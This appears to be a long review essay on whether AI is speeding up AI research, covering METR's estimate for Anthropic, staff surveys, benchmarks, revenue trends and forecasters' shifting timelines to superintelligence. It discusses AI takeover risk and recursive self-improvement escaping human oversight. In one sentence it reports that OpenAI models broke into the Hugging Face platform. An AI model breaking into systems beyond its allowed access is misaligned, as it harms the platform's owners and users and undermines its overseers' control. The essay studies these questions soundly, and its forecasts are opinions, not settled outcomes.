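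The volume of code is somewhat more informative. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the number of lines and not their quality.

Thomas Kwa (2026), of METR, tried to work out what the eightfold increase implies for research. He assumed the new code is as good and as concise as the old, then applied several standard economic models of how coding combines with other work. All of them implied that AI coding tools had more than doubled a researcher's total output. He presents this as a personal opinion that others at METR disagree with.

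The estimated gain in a researcher's output depends heavily on the assumed quality of the AI's code. Suppose coding and all other work count equally, so that output is proportional to the square root of coding multiplied by the square root of everything else. Eight times as much code then raises output 2.8-fold. But if the code is so verbose that eight lines do what two did before, output rises only 1.4-fold.

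Anthropic also surveys its staff. *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI* (Shibu, 2025) reports that, in an August 2025 study of 132 engineers, employees could fully delegate up to 20% of their tasks to Claude, mainly tedious ones. By October 2026, staff using the most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, double what staff had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

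These last figures come from informal emoji polls on the messaging service Slack, and METR treated them as very loose evidence. They are also averages, which a few extreme answers can raise considerably. If nine people report a threefold gain and one reports a 93-fold gain, the average is twelvefold.

METR (2026) had already judged that an earlier Anthropic staff survey provided little evidence about risk, citing the small sample, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed the questions. METR's own trial with programmers had also shown how badly people can misjudge the effect of AI on their work. A LessWrong commenter, wunan, made the same point about an Anthropic system card, the document a company publishes about a new model's abilities and risks. The card gave a median self-reported gain of twofold and a mean of more than threefold among heavy users, which wunan did not believe.

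The surveys are therefore poor evidence of the size of the gain. Their upward trend is slightly better evidence that the gain is growing, because people who always exaggerate by the same factor would still report a real increase correctly. But the trend could also come from people becoming more enthusiastic with each new model.

### The steadier public trend

Public scores do not show the rate of progress doubling after October 2025. According to Epoch AI's September 2026 figures, the best public ECI score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. It rose from 150 with OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year.

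Public progress did accelerate earlier. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves, including straight lines and hyperbolas, to four measures of capability and tested how well each curve predicted held-back data. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Epoch AI attributes the acceleration to reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering.

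That earlier acceleration came from a new way of training models and didn't require AI systems to do the research, so a speed-up isn't necessarily a sign of feedback. If developers occasionally find such methods, progress will sometimes speed up without a self-sustaining loop.

Two main explanations could reconcile the steady public trend with METR's result. One is that Anthropic was catching up. Suppose the best models improve by 15 points a year and a company starts 15 points behind. If it catches up within a year, it gains 30 points, twice the general pace, even though the frontier has not accelerated. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam attributes much of Anthropic's publicly visible acceleration to this effect.

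The other explanation is that progress was fastest in models the public had not seen. thezvi argues that the unreleased models make it untenable to interpret the trend as steady progress with a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview, although the public models alone look that way. Brinsa similarly reports that the newer unreleased models made a lasting change in the trend look more plausible than a single jump.

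If Anthropic was only catching up, its progress should slow to the general pace once it leads. If its best models keep gaining points twice as fast after that, the public trend should eventually steepen too, unless the company stops releasing them.

Revenue is another public measure, but the growth rate of total revenue can rise even when no single company's growth rate does. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd added up the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini. The total grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in the first months of 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, so the combined rate rose as Anthropic became a larger part of the total.

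In a made-up case, one company starts with revenue of 10 and grows 3.5-fold a year, while another starts with 1 and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third. Neither company's growth rate has changed, and the combined rate can never exceed tenfold. Todd asked whether Anthropic could keep up its own pace once it made up most of the total. If it could, the industry's growth would settle at a faster rate.

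### Real tasks at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI has published more detail than Anthropic about how AI performs on everyday research work. In September 2026, it reported its agents' monthly success rates on real tasks of different lengths, and it updated the figures in November. The September report said the agents completed 86% of tasks under 15 minutes long without help. Google DeepMind released a similar chart for a single period with its Gemini 4 Argon model.

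Naam bases his case against the benchmarks on these records. He calculates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. His OpenAI figure is higher than the company's own because he adjusts for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for faulty tools.

On METR's benchmark, Claude Mythos Preview had an 80% horizon of four hours in early 2026. Forecasters estimate newer models' horizons from their ECI capability scores, since every five extra points have gone with roughly a doubling of the 80% horizon. Naam finds that this method gives horizons 33 times as long as OpenAI's real figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The estimates would be about nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google. The original *AI 2027* scenario, a 2025 forecast of a fast takeoff, overestimates real task lengths more than a hundredfold.

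Some of the gap arises because METR times newcomers to a project, and an expert in the area can be up to ten times as fast. Naam accepts this, and accounting for it would reduce the gaps to about threefold and fourfold. The rest could arise because real work is messier, with unclear instructions and no prewritten test for the answer.

The 80% standard also makes the real tasks that agents can complete look especially short. OpenAI's 46% success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks suggests that its agents succeed half the time on tasks of around two hours, more than seven times the length at which they succeed 80% of the time. The right standard depends on how much trouble a failure causes. A 50% success rate is very useful if a researcher can spot a bad result at a glance, but even 80% may not be enough if checking takes as long as doing the work.

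A gap in level can close quickly under exponential growth. Naam points out that a hundredfold difference is only about seven doublings. If the real horizon started that far behind and doubled every four months, it would reach the benchmark horizon's current level in a little over two years, although the benchmark horizon would also have grown by then.

His more important argument is therefore that OpenAI's 80% horizon on real tasks rose far more slowly between June and October than the benchmark extrapolations predicted, which widened the gap. If this continues, the timing errors in forecasts based on benchmark horizons will grow each year.

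However, four months is a short record, and the 80% horizon can lag behind other measures, as it did on METR's tasks in early 2026. For instance, OpenAI's success rate on longer tasks doubled between March and October. Researchers also choose which tasks to give to AI. As they come to trust it, they may give it vaguer and harder work of the same length, which would hold down the measured success rate even while the models improved.

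Naam's evidence shows that a company can't count on an AI to finish a day's research without help just because its benchmark horizon is many hours. It is weaker evidence about how much AI speeds up research, because the figures measure AI's success without help, while most of the gain Anthropic reports comes from people working with AI.

Naam also criticises Anthropic for hiding its evidence and asks it to be as open as OpenAI and Google. Anthropic has the strongest reported acceleration but has published the least about how its AI performs on real tasks, and no one has published both kinds of record for the same company.

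### How short tasks can go with a doubled pace

A company can double its pace even if its AI systems can reliably finish only short tasks on their own. Suppose a researcher's day of work divides into 32 15-minute pieces, and AI succeeds at each piece 80% of the time. If the failures are independent, the chance that AI working alone completes all 32 without a mistake is 0.8³², or less than one in a thousand.

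If the researcher supervises, giving the instructions and checking the result takes three minutes per piece, and redoing the one piece in five that fails takes 15 minutes. The average piece then takes 3 + 0.2 × 15 = 6 minutes. The whole job takes a little over three hours instead of eight, so the researcher works 2.5 times as fast.

If instructing the AI and checking its work take 12 minutes per piece, the average rises to 15 minutes and the gain disappears. This may partly explain why METR's first trial with programmers found no benefit. It also means that the same success rate can save a lot of time in one kind of research and none in another.

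The example underestimates how well agents work unaided, because real agents notice some of their own mistakes. By the same calculation, agents would complete about 7% of three-hour tasks, but OpenAI reports that they complete 46% of tasks that take two to four hours.

Making researchers faster speeds up the whole company by a smaller factor, because research also needs compute. Suppose labour makes up a third of research effort and the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is 1, as in the middle case that Whitfill and Wu consider. If compute stays fixed, making labour 2.5 times as productive multiplies research effort by the cube root of 2.5, or about 1.4. To double research effort, labour would have to become eight times as productive.

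On the same assumptions, the twelvefold gain reported by Anthropic's staff would raise research effort about 2.3-fold. That is close to METR's estimate, but the agreement is weak evidence because the twelvefold figure is so unreliable. The calculation does show that a very large gain in individuals' work is compatible with a much smaller one for the company. Running many agents at once could help turn a 2.5-fold gain on one job into an eightfold gain in total work, provided the researcher can keep up with the checking.

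### A single doubling or a continuing acceleration

A doubled pace fits several very different futures. The table gives three made-up ones, with the pace of progress in 2025 set at 1.

| Year | The doubling lasts | The doubling fades | The doubling repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2026 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2027 | 2 | 1.6 | 4 |
| 2028 | 2 | 1.3 | 8 |

In the first future, AI tools give research one large boost, and further improvements to the tools add nothing. In the second, AI keeps getting more useful, but research gets harder faster. In the third, each generation of AI speeds up research by more than the growing difficulty slows it down. All three are identical up to 2026, so the doubling by itself supports the claim that AI speeds up AI research but leaves open whether there will be an explosion.

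The case for the third future depends on signs that the speed-up is still growing. METR reports that some growth rates have recently risen further, but the size of those rises is not public. Staff-reported gains doubled within a few months. thezvi notes that estimates of the acceleration have climbed from about 1.7 in the system card for Anthropic's Haiku model to 1.9 in METR's report. That could mean progress is still speeding up, but even if the pace changed only once, adding newer models to the analysis can raise the estimate because they provide more evidence of the change.

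METR's account of the causes also bears on whether the pace is still rising. If causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025 and now account for only a fifth of the speed-up, there are probably two possible explanations. Those causes may have weakened as AI's contribution grew, in which case the total could have stayed at about twice the earlier pace. Or AI's contribution may have added to theirs, so that the pace kept rising. An average over the year since October 2025 cannot distinguish between the two.

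Even a pace that kept rising would not show that the acceleration was self-sustaining if the company were also hiring faster or buying chips at a growing rate. METR has taken the substantial step of ruling out faster growth in training compute as a cause, but one researcher's remark about hiring shows that it has not ruled out every outside cause.

Knowing the length of a development cycle would also help. Anthropic's three unreleased models finished training a month or two apart. If each had contributed substantially to the next, the loop would already be repeating several times a year. But companies can prepare several training runs at once, so these gaps may be much shorter than the generation time Ord wants companies to report.

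METR concludes that, with no observed bottleneck and no strongly diminishing returns, there is a significant risk of even faster acceleration. The published record supports this judgement about what could happen next better than it supports the claim that a self-sustaining acceleration has begun. McCandlish wrote on 5 November that Anthropic planned to share its own analysis of the pace in the coming weeks. That analysis would need to give the rate of improvement for successive periods, and the growth of staff and compute in each, to distinguish a single doubling from a continuing acceleration.

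## What researchers and forecasters expect

Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, used to expect AI systems to surpass the best human AI researchers in about 2030. According to thezvi, he moved that date to 2027 after METR published its report on Anthropic in November 2026. Other well-known forecasters also shortened their timelines that month, although the report could not show whether the doubled pace would keep rising.

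Opinions like these are useful evidence if the people who hold them know something outsiders don't, or have a good forecasting record. It also matters which event they are predicting.

### Interviews with 25 researchers

Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes and asked for the researcher's reasons as well as their conclusions. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were at universities, and five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits.

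The interviewers defined an intelligence explosion as AI developing more advanced AI, faster and better each time, until the process sustains itself without human intervention. This is close to self-sustaining acceleration, but the definition doesn't exclude cases where companies are still buying more chips. Someone could therefore expect such an explosion only because they expect compute to keep growing.

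The sample can't show what AI researchers in general believe. Field and colleagues invited 182 people they had found through papers on the subject, conference workshops and personal recommendations, and about one in seven accepted. People who already took self-improvement seriously were therefore probably more likely to take part. Field alone identified the themes in the transcripts, and Claude sorted the participants' positions for the charts.

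Twenty of the 25 participants named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI systems could recursively improve themselves. But in 16 of the interviews, participants raised technical doubts about explosive growth. Many evidently thought an explosion was plausible enough to worry about but were not convinced it would happen.

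Company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automated research through gradual improvements. University researchers more often saw major obstacles that would require conceptual breakthroughs, but one professor described AI research as a huge search through design choices and saw no obstacle to automating a PhD student's work.

Participants offered several explanations for the split. Company researchers had watched objections to AI progress fail, and their managers encouraged them to discuss self-improvement. But people who believe in rapid progress are also more likely to join these companies, and the companies have to impress investors. At universities, decades of broken promises about AI have made researchers sceptical, and one PhD student said that anyone who raised the subject risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". A professor from China reported that people there also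 doubted an intelligence explosion, and that Chinese companies cared more about applications.

Both groups therefore have reasons to favor one view. Company researchers have better evidence of how fast AI is improving and how much it helps them, but this evidence doesn't show how much harder the next improvements will be.

Participants named compute as a possible limit in 11 interviews and data in five. Fifteen participants distinguished between carrying out research and having good ideas, and often expected ideas to be harder to automate. One PhD student argued that most research ideas are mediocre and a few are extremely valuable, while models tend to learn what is typical in their data. Two others thought AI could easily produce ideas but would struggle to tell good ones from bad.

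A company researcher argued the opposite, that human time stops limiting progress once a model can evaluate its own answers well enough. A test by Kirgis and colleagues a year later suggests that evaluation alone may not be enough, because largely sound criticism from an AI reviewer did not improve their agents' research.

Field and colleagues also asked what would change people's minds. The most common answer was better coding, such as writing 10,000 lines of correct code. Others mentioned an AI that trains a model by itself, or one that makes researchers ten times as productive. One company researcher planned around METR's time horizons, assuming they would double every four months and reach 40 hours after about five more doublings, which would be roughly spring 2027.

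Most of these milestones concern when AI will automate research, not whether the loop accelerates afterwards.

### Why a date for general AI leaves the explosion open

In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander, who helped write the *AI 2027* scenario, estimates a 25% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs.

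Those dates are based largely on the trend in time horizons. Alexander treats recursive self-improvement as a reason AGI might come sooner, and calls its speed one of the biggest unknowns in his model. Nobody has seen what happens when there is far more research talent than compute. He thinks progress could then fizzle out or "go vertical".

Two people could agree that AGI will arrive in 2034, while one expects superintelligence a year later and the other in 2060. An explosion could also begin before AGI, if AI systems became very good at AI research but remained poor at most other jobs. Even a correct date for AGI would not show how soon the economy would change. Alexander gives only a 50% chance that AI will be doing half of knowledge work within ten years of being able to do 90% of it.

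*AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports two forecasts of whether an intelligence explosion would, before 2029, produce AI more competent than any human expert. Ege Erdil, who worked on Epoch AI's estimates of r, put the chance at about 20%. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, put it at more than 50%.

Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, so he thinks a much later date is likely but an early one is a real possibility. The two agreed that their probabilities did not differ hugely and that society needs a plan either way.

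One outcome would not settle who is the better forecaster. Suppose Kokotajlo's probability is exactly 50%. If no such explosion happens before 2029, Erdil will have given that outcome 80% and Kokotajlo 50%, a ratio of only 1.6 to 1 in Erdil's favour. If it does happen, the ratio will be 2.5 to 1 in Kokotajlo's favour.

### How *AI 2027* reaches superintelligence

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* in April 2025. In its scenario, as summarised in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, AI agents improve gradually through 2025 and 2026. In 2027 coding agents become good enough to speed up AI research substantially. This causes an intelligence explosion, in which AI passes the human level in mid-2027 and reaches superintelligence by early 2028.

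At first, people direct the AI systems' research. The systems then run open-ended research programmes on thousands of chips, and finally improve themselves faster than people can follow. The group's later model divides the process into automated coding, automated research taste (judgement about which experiments to run) and the explosion itself. Automated coding makes experiments quicker to build, but the second stage requires the kind of judgement that AI systems still lacked in several tests in 2026.

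According to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*, Kokotajlo said the group's timelines were already longer than 2027 when it published the scenario, so the scenario was not the group's median forecast. A scenario built by always choosing the most likely next step can easily finish earlier than its writers expect overall.

Suppose a forecast has three steps, and each has a 60% chance of taking four months and a 40% chance of taking sixteen. A scenario that uses the most likely time for each step ends after a year. But the chance that all three steps go that quickly is only about 22%, and the median total is two years. If 2027 ends without an intelligence explosion, that will count against the scenario's timetable, but much less against a forecast with a median of 2030.

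### Grades for the scenario

*Checking in on AI-2027*, the first independent check of the scenario, was favourable. It found that nearly everything the scenario predicted would happen by August 2025 had happened by the end of September, and described progress as about a month behind. This small delay came over a short period, with events expected about five months after publication taking about six. These were also the easiest predictions to check.

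In the scenario's own grading, progress was at 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, something predicted for ten months after publication would take about fifteen months. The overall score needs careful reading because it combines uneven results. On the blog Second Thoughts, a critic objected that the 65% mostly reflected benchmark scores and data-centre construction, while AI's uplift had reached only 17% of the prediction. Company revenue stood at 80%, and a co-author of the scenario replied that it had since exceeded the prediction.

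Uplift is the part of the *AI 2027* forecast most relevant to an intelligence explosion, because the scenario's explosion starts when AI speeds up research. Benchmark scores and spending could match the scenario even if the feedback loop were weak. On the grades available then, the uplift forecast had done worst.

### The AI Futures Project's changing dates

The group has changed its forecasts several times since, and the milestones have changed too:

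| When | Forecast |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | Explosion in 2027, superintelligence by early 2028 (the scenario) |
| December 2025 | Fully automated coding in the early 2030s, superintelligence in 2034 (the new model) |
| Spring 2026 | Kokotajlo's median for automated coding is mid-2028, previously late 2029 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo gives a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 |
| November 2026 | All the forecasters in the group think a superhuman AI researcher is likely in 2027 |

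AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines automated coding as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A further milestone, the superhuman AI researcher, is reached when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI.

The December dates were later because the model changed. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put full coding automation three to five years later than the group's earlier model did, largely because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before automation was complete.

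The group also became less satisfied with time horizons as a guide. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain that nobody knows what horizon corresponds to automated coding, or whether any finite horizon does. They preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up engineers. They subtract 1 from the speed-up and assume that the remainder doubles at regular intervals. If AI makes engineers 1.5 times as fast, the next three doublings would make them 2, 3 and 5 times as fast.

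After METR's report appeared, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast. In METR's figures, the pace doubled overall and would have risen to 1.2 times the old one from other causes alone, so AI again accounts for a factor of about 1.7 (2 ÷ 1.2).

In Kokotajlo's version of the model less than three months earlier, the probability of a speed-up that large by November had been under 4%. The group calculated that AI-driven acceleration, which had been the part of the *AI 2027* forecast furthest behind schedule, was now five months ahead. However, the earlier grade and METR's estimate may not measure quite the same thing.

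Lifland and colleagues then used several methods to date a superhuman AI researcher:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-ups that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing research benefit of each ECI point | July or December 2027 |
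| Keep only the runs of the full model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The last date moves later if the runs must also match a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026. The group gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. All these forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much.

The methods share much of their evidence, so their agreement provides less support than agreement between independent methods would. Several use data from Anthropic or METR's study of it, so an error there could move all their estimates in the same direction. METR would not have been surprised by an overall pace of 1.3. At that pace, if AI still caused 80% of the increase, its contribution would be a speed-up of only about 1.2, which would not have required such a large change of view.

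The first three methods also leave out any further acceleration from automation, so they are evidence only about timing. The update's title dates an intelligence explosion to 2027, but that conclusion also depends on what happens after the takeover.

thezvi gives a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a chance below 50%, though not far below. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence that year as the expected outcome. He also criticises forecasters for waiting until METR confirmed what the companies had been saying.

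### Christiano's one-in-three chance

Paul Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center, which studies how to make AI systems do what people intend, and previously led AI safety at the US government's main AI agency. In *Paul Christiano*, an interview published on 16 November (Patel, 2026), he gave a one-in-three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year, assuming AI development does not slow down.

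In *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), the text of three public lectures, Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 50% if developers built AI in the fastest and easiest way they could. He stressed that no quantitative model or comparable past event supplies such a number, and that any figure is one person's subjective opinion.

In *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, thezvi quotes Christiano as saying that two developments had changed his mind over the preceding two months: AI's performance on research problems in mathematics and computer science, and the evidence from METR and Anthropic about the pace of progress.

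He used mathematics as a model for AI research. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that he argued AI had produced more mathematical advances in October than the previous decade had seen, and asked what would happen if the same occurred in machine learning. He granted that machine learning is messier and needs more compute, but thought the money and effort going into automating it could partly offset those difficulties.

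The comparison with mathematics supports the possibility of a burst, since a field can apparently speed up suddenly once AI systems become good enough at its central tasks. It is weaker evidence for self-sustaining acceleration, because a new theorem does not usually make the next AI system better at proving theorems. Mathematics also needs far fewer large experiments than AI research, so it is a poor test of the compute bottleneck.

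### Forecasts that were too fast or too slow

Forecasters have erred in both directions. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, and *AI 2027* overestimated early uplift. In January 2026, the risk expert Malcolm Murray said many people had lengthened their timelines over the past year as they realised how uneven AI's abilities were (HotNews.ro, *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră*, 2026). By November, several prominent forecasters were shortening theirs.

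Kokotajlo's reputation rests partly on a 2021 essay about the years to 2026. Scott Alexander judged most of it accurate on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, but listed three errors. Two events happened earlier than predicted, as American restrictions on chip exports to China came in late 2022 instead of mid-2024, and AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2022 instead of 2025. The third error was a predicted rise in AI propaganda that did not happen. Alexander is a colleague of Kokotajlo's, so his verdict is not independent. The essay's forecasts also stop before any intelligence explosion, so their accuracy is only weak evidence about one.

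Other forecasters expected less progress than they saw. According to thezvi, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Christiano said the most obvious mistake in his past predictions was expecting AI to move much more slowly than it did. *METR Time Horizons*, written after METR's January 2026 update, predicted that progress would probably return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning used a sizeable share of compute. METR found no such slowdown at Anthropic by October.

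Several of these forecasts look too slow mainly because of METR's estimate. If Anthropic's true pace was 1.3 times the old pace, Greenblatt was about right. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes a clearer error. Its author had expected time horizons on large, easily checked software tasks to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks, but they were about twenty times as long.

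The same post estimates that horizons on companies' real tasks are a half or a third of METR's, and reports no sign that the gap is growing rapidly. In Naam's comparison with benchmark extrapolations, the gap widened. Once Naam's figures are adjusted for METR's use of newcomers, the two disagree more about the trend than about the present level. An AI that can complete very large checkable tasks but not ordinary office ones could surprise both optimists and sceptics, depending on which tasks they forecast.

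Some forecasts are still open. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* tried to make Anthropic's forecast checkable and argued that it was unlikely to come true.

### Evidence about speed and evidence about the loop

In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Tom Davidson, who helped write Forethought's estimates of r, updated strongly towards shorter timelines but only moderately towards an intelligence explosion. To explain the difference, he divides the feedback loop into three stages.

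In the first stage, more capable AI supplies more research labour. Davidson thinks this stage is much stronger than he had believed, because the extra labour appeared while ECI scores rose by only about two years' worth of progress. He would have expected it to take more.

The second stage turns labour into total research effort, which also depends on compute. METR's result counts against the view that extra labour is nearly useless without more compute, but Davidson finds a more moderate view more plausible, in which compute shortages might cap progress at several times today's pace. A doubling is too small to test that. Progress may also depend on algorithms that only work in ever larger training runs. He therefore changed his view of this stage only slightly.

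In the third stage, research effort produces more capable AI. Progress not caused by AI suggests that research was paying off somewhat better than he had thought. Someone who doubts that AI caused the acceleration has to revise their view of this stage more, unless hiring or compute for experiments also grew faster.

The loop's strength is the product of the strengths of its stages, so a large increase in one can still leave the loop too weak. Cunningham and colleagues' main inputs imply a strength of 0.56. If the first stage were 50% stronger, the total would rise to 0.84, still short of 1. A further 20% increase in either of the other stages would bring it to about 1.01. These increases are hypothetical, but they show why a modest change in the later stages could determine whether the loop reaches 1.

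Most of the November forecasts rest on the first stage or on recent speed. In the subtitle of *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) includes the missing condition when she writes that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year "if acceleration compounds". Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in its study of Anthropic.

The AI Futures Project's changes to its forecast dates provide some evidence about the mechanism. In December 2025 it moved the dates later, largely because it expected less speed-up from partly automated research. In November 2026 it moved them earlier, mainly because METR found a larger speed-up. This speed-up is part of the feedback loop, so forecasters were right to take it seriously. But neither change came from a new measurement of how fast research gets harder or how well labour can replace compute.

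Davidson concludes that the evidence favours accelerating progress but is not overwhelming, and that "it could still go either way". He expects progress to become much faster once AI automates AI research, whether or not it then keeps accelerating.

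## Proposals to drop, rename or keep the idea

Several technology executives announced that the Singularity had already arrived while forecasters were still arguing about whether the self-improvement loop would sustain itself. Hardly anyone who replied to the executives used "Singularity" in the same sense.

### Claims that the Singularity has arrived

On 25 July 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity". Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter quote him in the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026) and say he is wrong. According to The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, Elon Musk had made the same claim a few weeks earlier. In May, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said humanity was at the "foothills of the singularity".

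Marcus replied that none of these executives had defined what they meant, and then tried several meanings himself. He argued that AI has not brought the age of abundance that Musk promises, that employers who boasted of replacing staff with AI have quietly rehired people, and that people can still switch the systems off. These are reasonable objections to three different claims, but none shows whether AI is speeding up AI research.

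Bostrom doubted that anyone could tell exactly when the Singularity had begun. He compared it to falling into a black hole, where a traveller passes the point of no return without noticing. He saw the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement, but said that current systems cannot keep learning, so using one is like working with a brilliant recruit who is always on their first day. If his black hole comparison holds, no observation made at the time could settle whether Altman was right.

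People use the word "singularity" to mean different things. Axios' *The singularity is here, again* (2023) described Silicon Valley as obsessed with the subject, with some believers expecting human extinction and others expecting people to merge with machines. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* complains that Singularity University, a Californian training company, uses the word for almost any rapid disruption, such as digital photography replacing film. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020) distinguishes a weak singularity, in which machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence, from a strong one, in which machine intelligence approaches infinity in finite time.

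Whether Altman was right depends on which meaning he had in mind:

| Meaning of "singularity" | Was it true in July 2026? |
|---|---|
| A fast-improving technology disrupts older ones | Probably, but it was also true of digital photography |
| Machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence | At some tasks, though not at others that any child can do |
| AI progress keeps speeding up through its own feedback | Nobody had shown it |
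| Machine intelligence becomes infinite | No |

Altman and Marcus could therefore agree about every measurement of AI and still disagree about the Singularity. A government that thought Altman was using the word in the third sense might prepare for an emergency, while one that thought he was using it in the first might do nothing.

Riemer and Peter say the term has a precise meaning, taken from Vinge, in which machines exceed human intelligence and repeatedly improve themselves. This definition is sensible, but it isn't Vinge's. In his own summary, Vinge mentions only the creation of superhuman intelligence, followed shortly by the end of the human era, and he allowed for routes that involved no self-improving machine.

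### Setting the idea aside

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for thinking about AI without an explosion in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so a normal technology can still have large effects. They expect AI to take decades to transform the economy, and faster invention to shorten that time only a little, because organisations are slow to redesign their work around a new tool and even slower to trust it where mistakes are dangerous.

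Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is stronger against a sudden break in history than against the feedback loop. Hospitals and banks may take years to adopt AI, but the companies that build it can use it in their own research at once. Although Narayanan and Kapoor reject the intelligence explosion as a forecast, they later published a statement of common ground with several *AI 2027* authors. Both groups agreed that a secret intelligence explosion would be bad and that governments should look out for one.

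They also predict that AI will not do much better than trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting events such as elections. If AI consistently did much better, that would weaken their view that human abilities are already close to the limit in much of what matters.

Riemer and Peter argue that it makes no sense to ask whether people or machines are more intelligent, because there is "no single ladder" of intelligence for both to climb. AI systems far exceed people at some tasks and fail at others that are easy for a child. Riemer and Peter also point out that a language model's internal settings are fixed once training ends. The OpenAI models that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026 therefore learned nothing from doing so.

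The ladder objection counts against saying that machines will "surpass" people in general, but it has little force against a claim about one ability, such as finding better training methods. Models that do well on some benchmarks also tend to do well on others, which is why Epoch AI can combine many benchmarks into one score. This suggests something like a shared ladder for models, if not for people. The point about fixed settings is weaker, because Good's argument requires a machine that can design a better successor, and a model can help design one without changing itself.

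El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, would drop the idea from policy. He divides risks into observable ones, such as job losses, bias and the concentration of computing power in a few firms, and speculative ones, including recursive self-improvement. He argues that governments should act on the observable risks, because sixty years after Good proposed the idea, nobody has seen a machine keep improving itself.

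His main evidence of diminishing returns is that yearly spending on AI research rose from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025, while the yearly gain on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. But MMLU scores can't exceed 100%, so gains have to shrink as models approach that limit, however fast AI is improving. El Louadi also wrote in November 2025, before most of the evidence that progress at Anthropic had sped up. His case for acting on present harms does not depend on these figures, because those harms would justify regulation even if an explosion were certain.

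Noah Smith, the economist who writes Noahpinion, takes no position on whether there will be an intelligence explosion. Introducing Naam's guest post in September 2026, he wrote that "the AI of 2040 is going to look godlike" whether or not one happens. In November he argued that if an explosion begins once AI reaches some level of ability, halving the pace of progress would only delay it, perhaps from 2032 to 2037. Safety research could use the extra time if progress were steady, but an explosion would move too fast for it to keep up. Only a complete halt would prevent an explosion, and Smith does not believe governments could enforce a halt.

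On this reasoning, the debate that Smith considers unimportant should matter to governments. If slowing AI down helps when progress is steady but fails when progress is explosive, a government needs to know which to expect before deciding whether to slow it down.

Smith also assumes that a slowdown would have an effect only before the explosion starts. In the simplest growth model, fewer chips slow the loop at every stage. If no research is duplicated, cutting the chips used for AI research to a quarter makes every stage take four times as long, so a process that would have run away in 30 months would take ten years. Governments would have to enforce the limit on every company with enough chips, which would be hard, but the policy is less extreme than a complete halt.

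### Changing what the idea is about

Other proposals keep the feedback but describe it differently. In his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*, Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, described it without a self-improving agent. Developing AI involves many separate tasks, such as preparing data and designing and testing models, and companies can automate each one with a different AI service. Better services then speed up the development of further services. The technology as a whole improves itself, although no single system rewrites itself or aims to.

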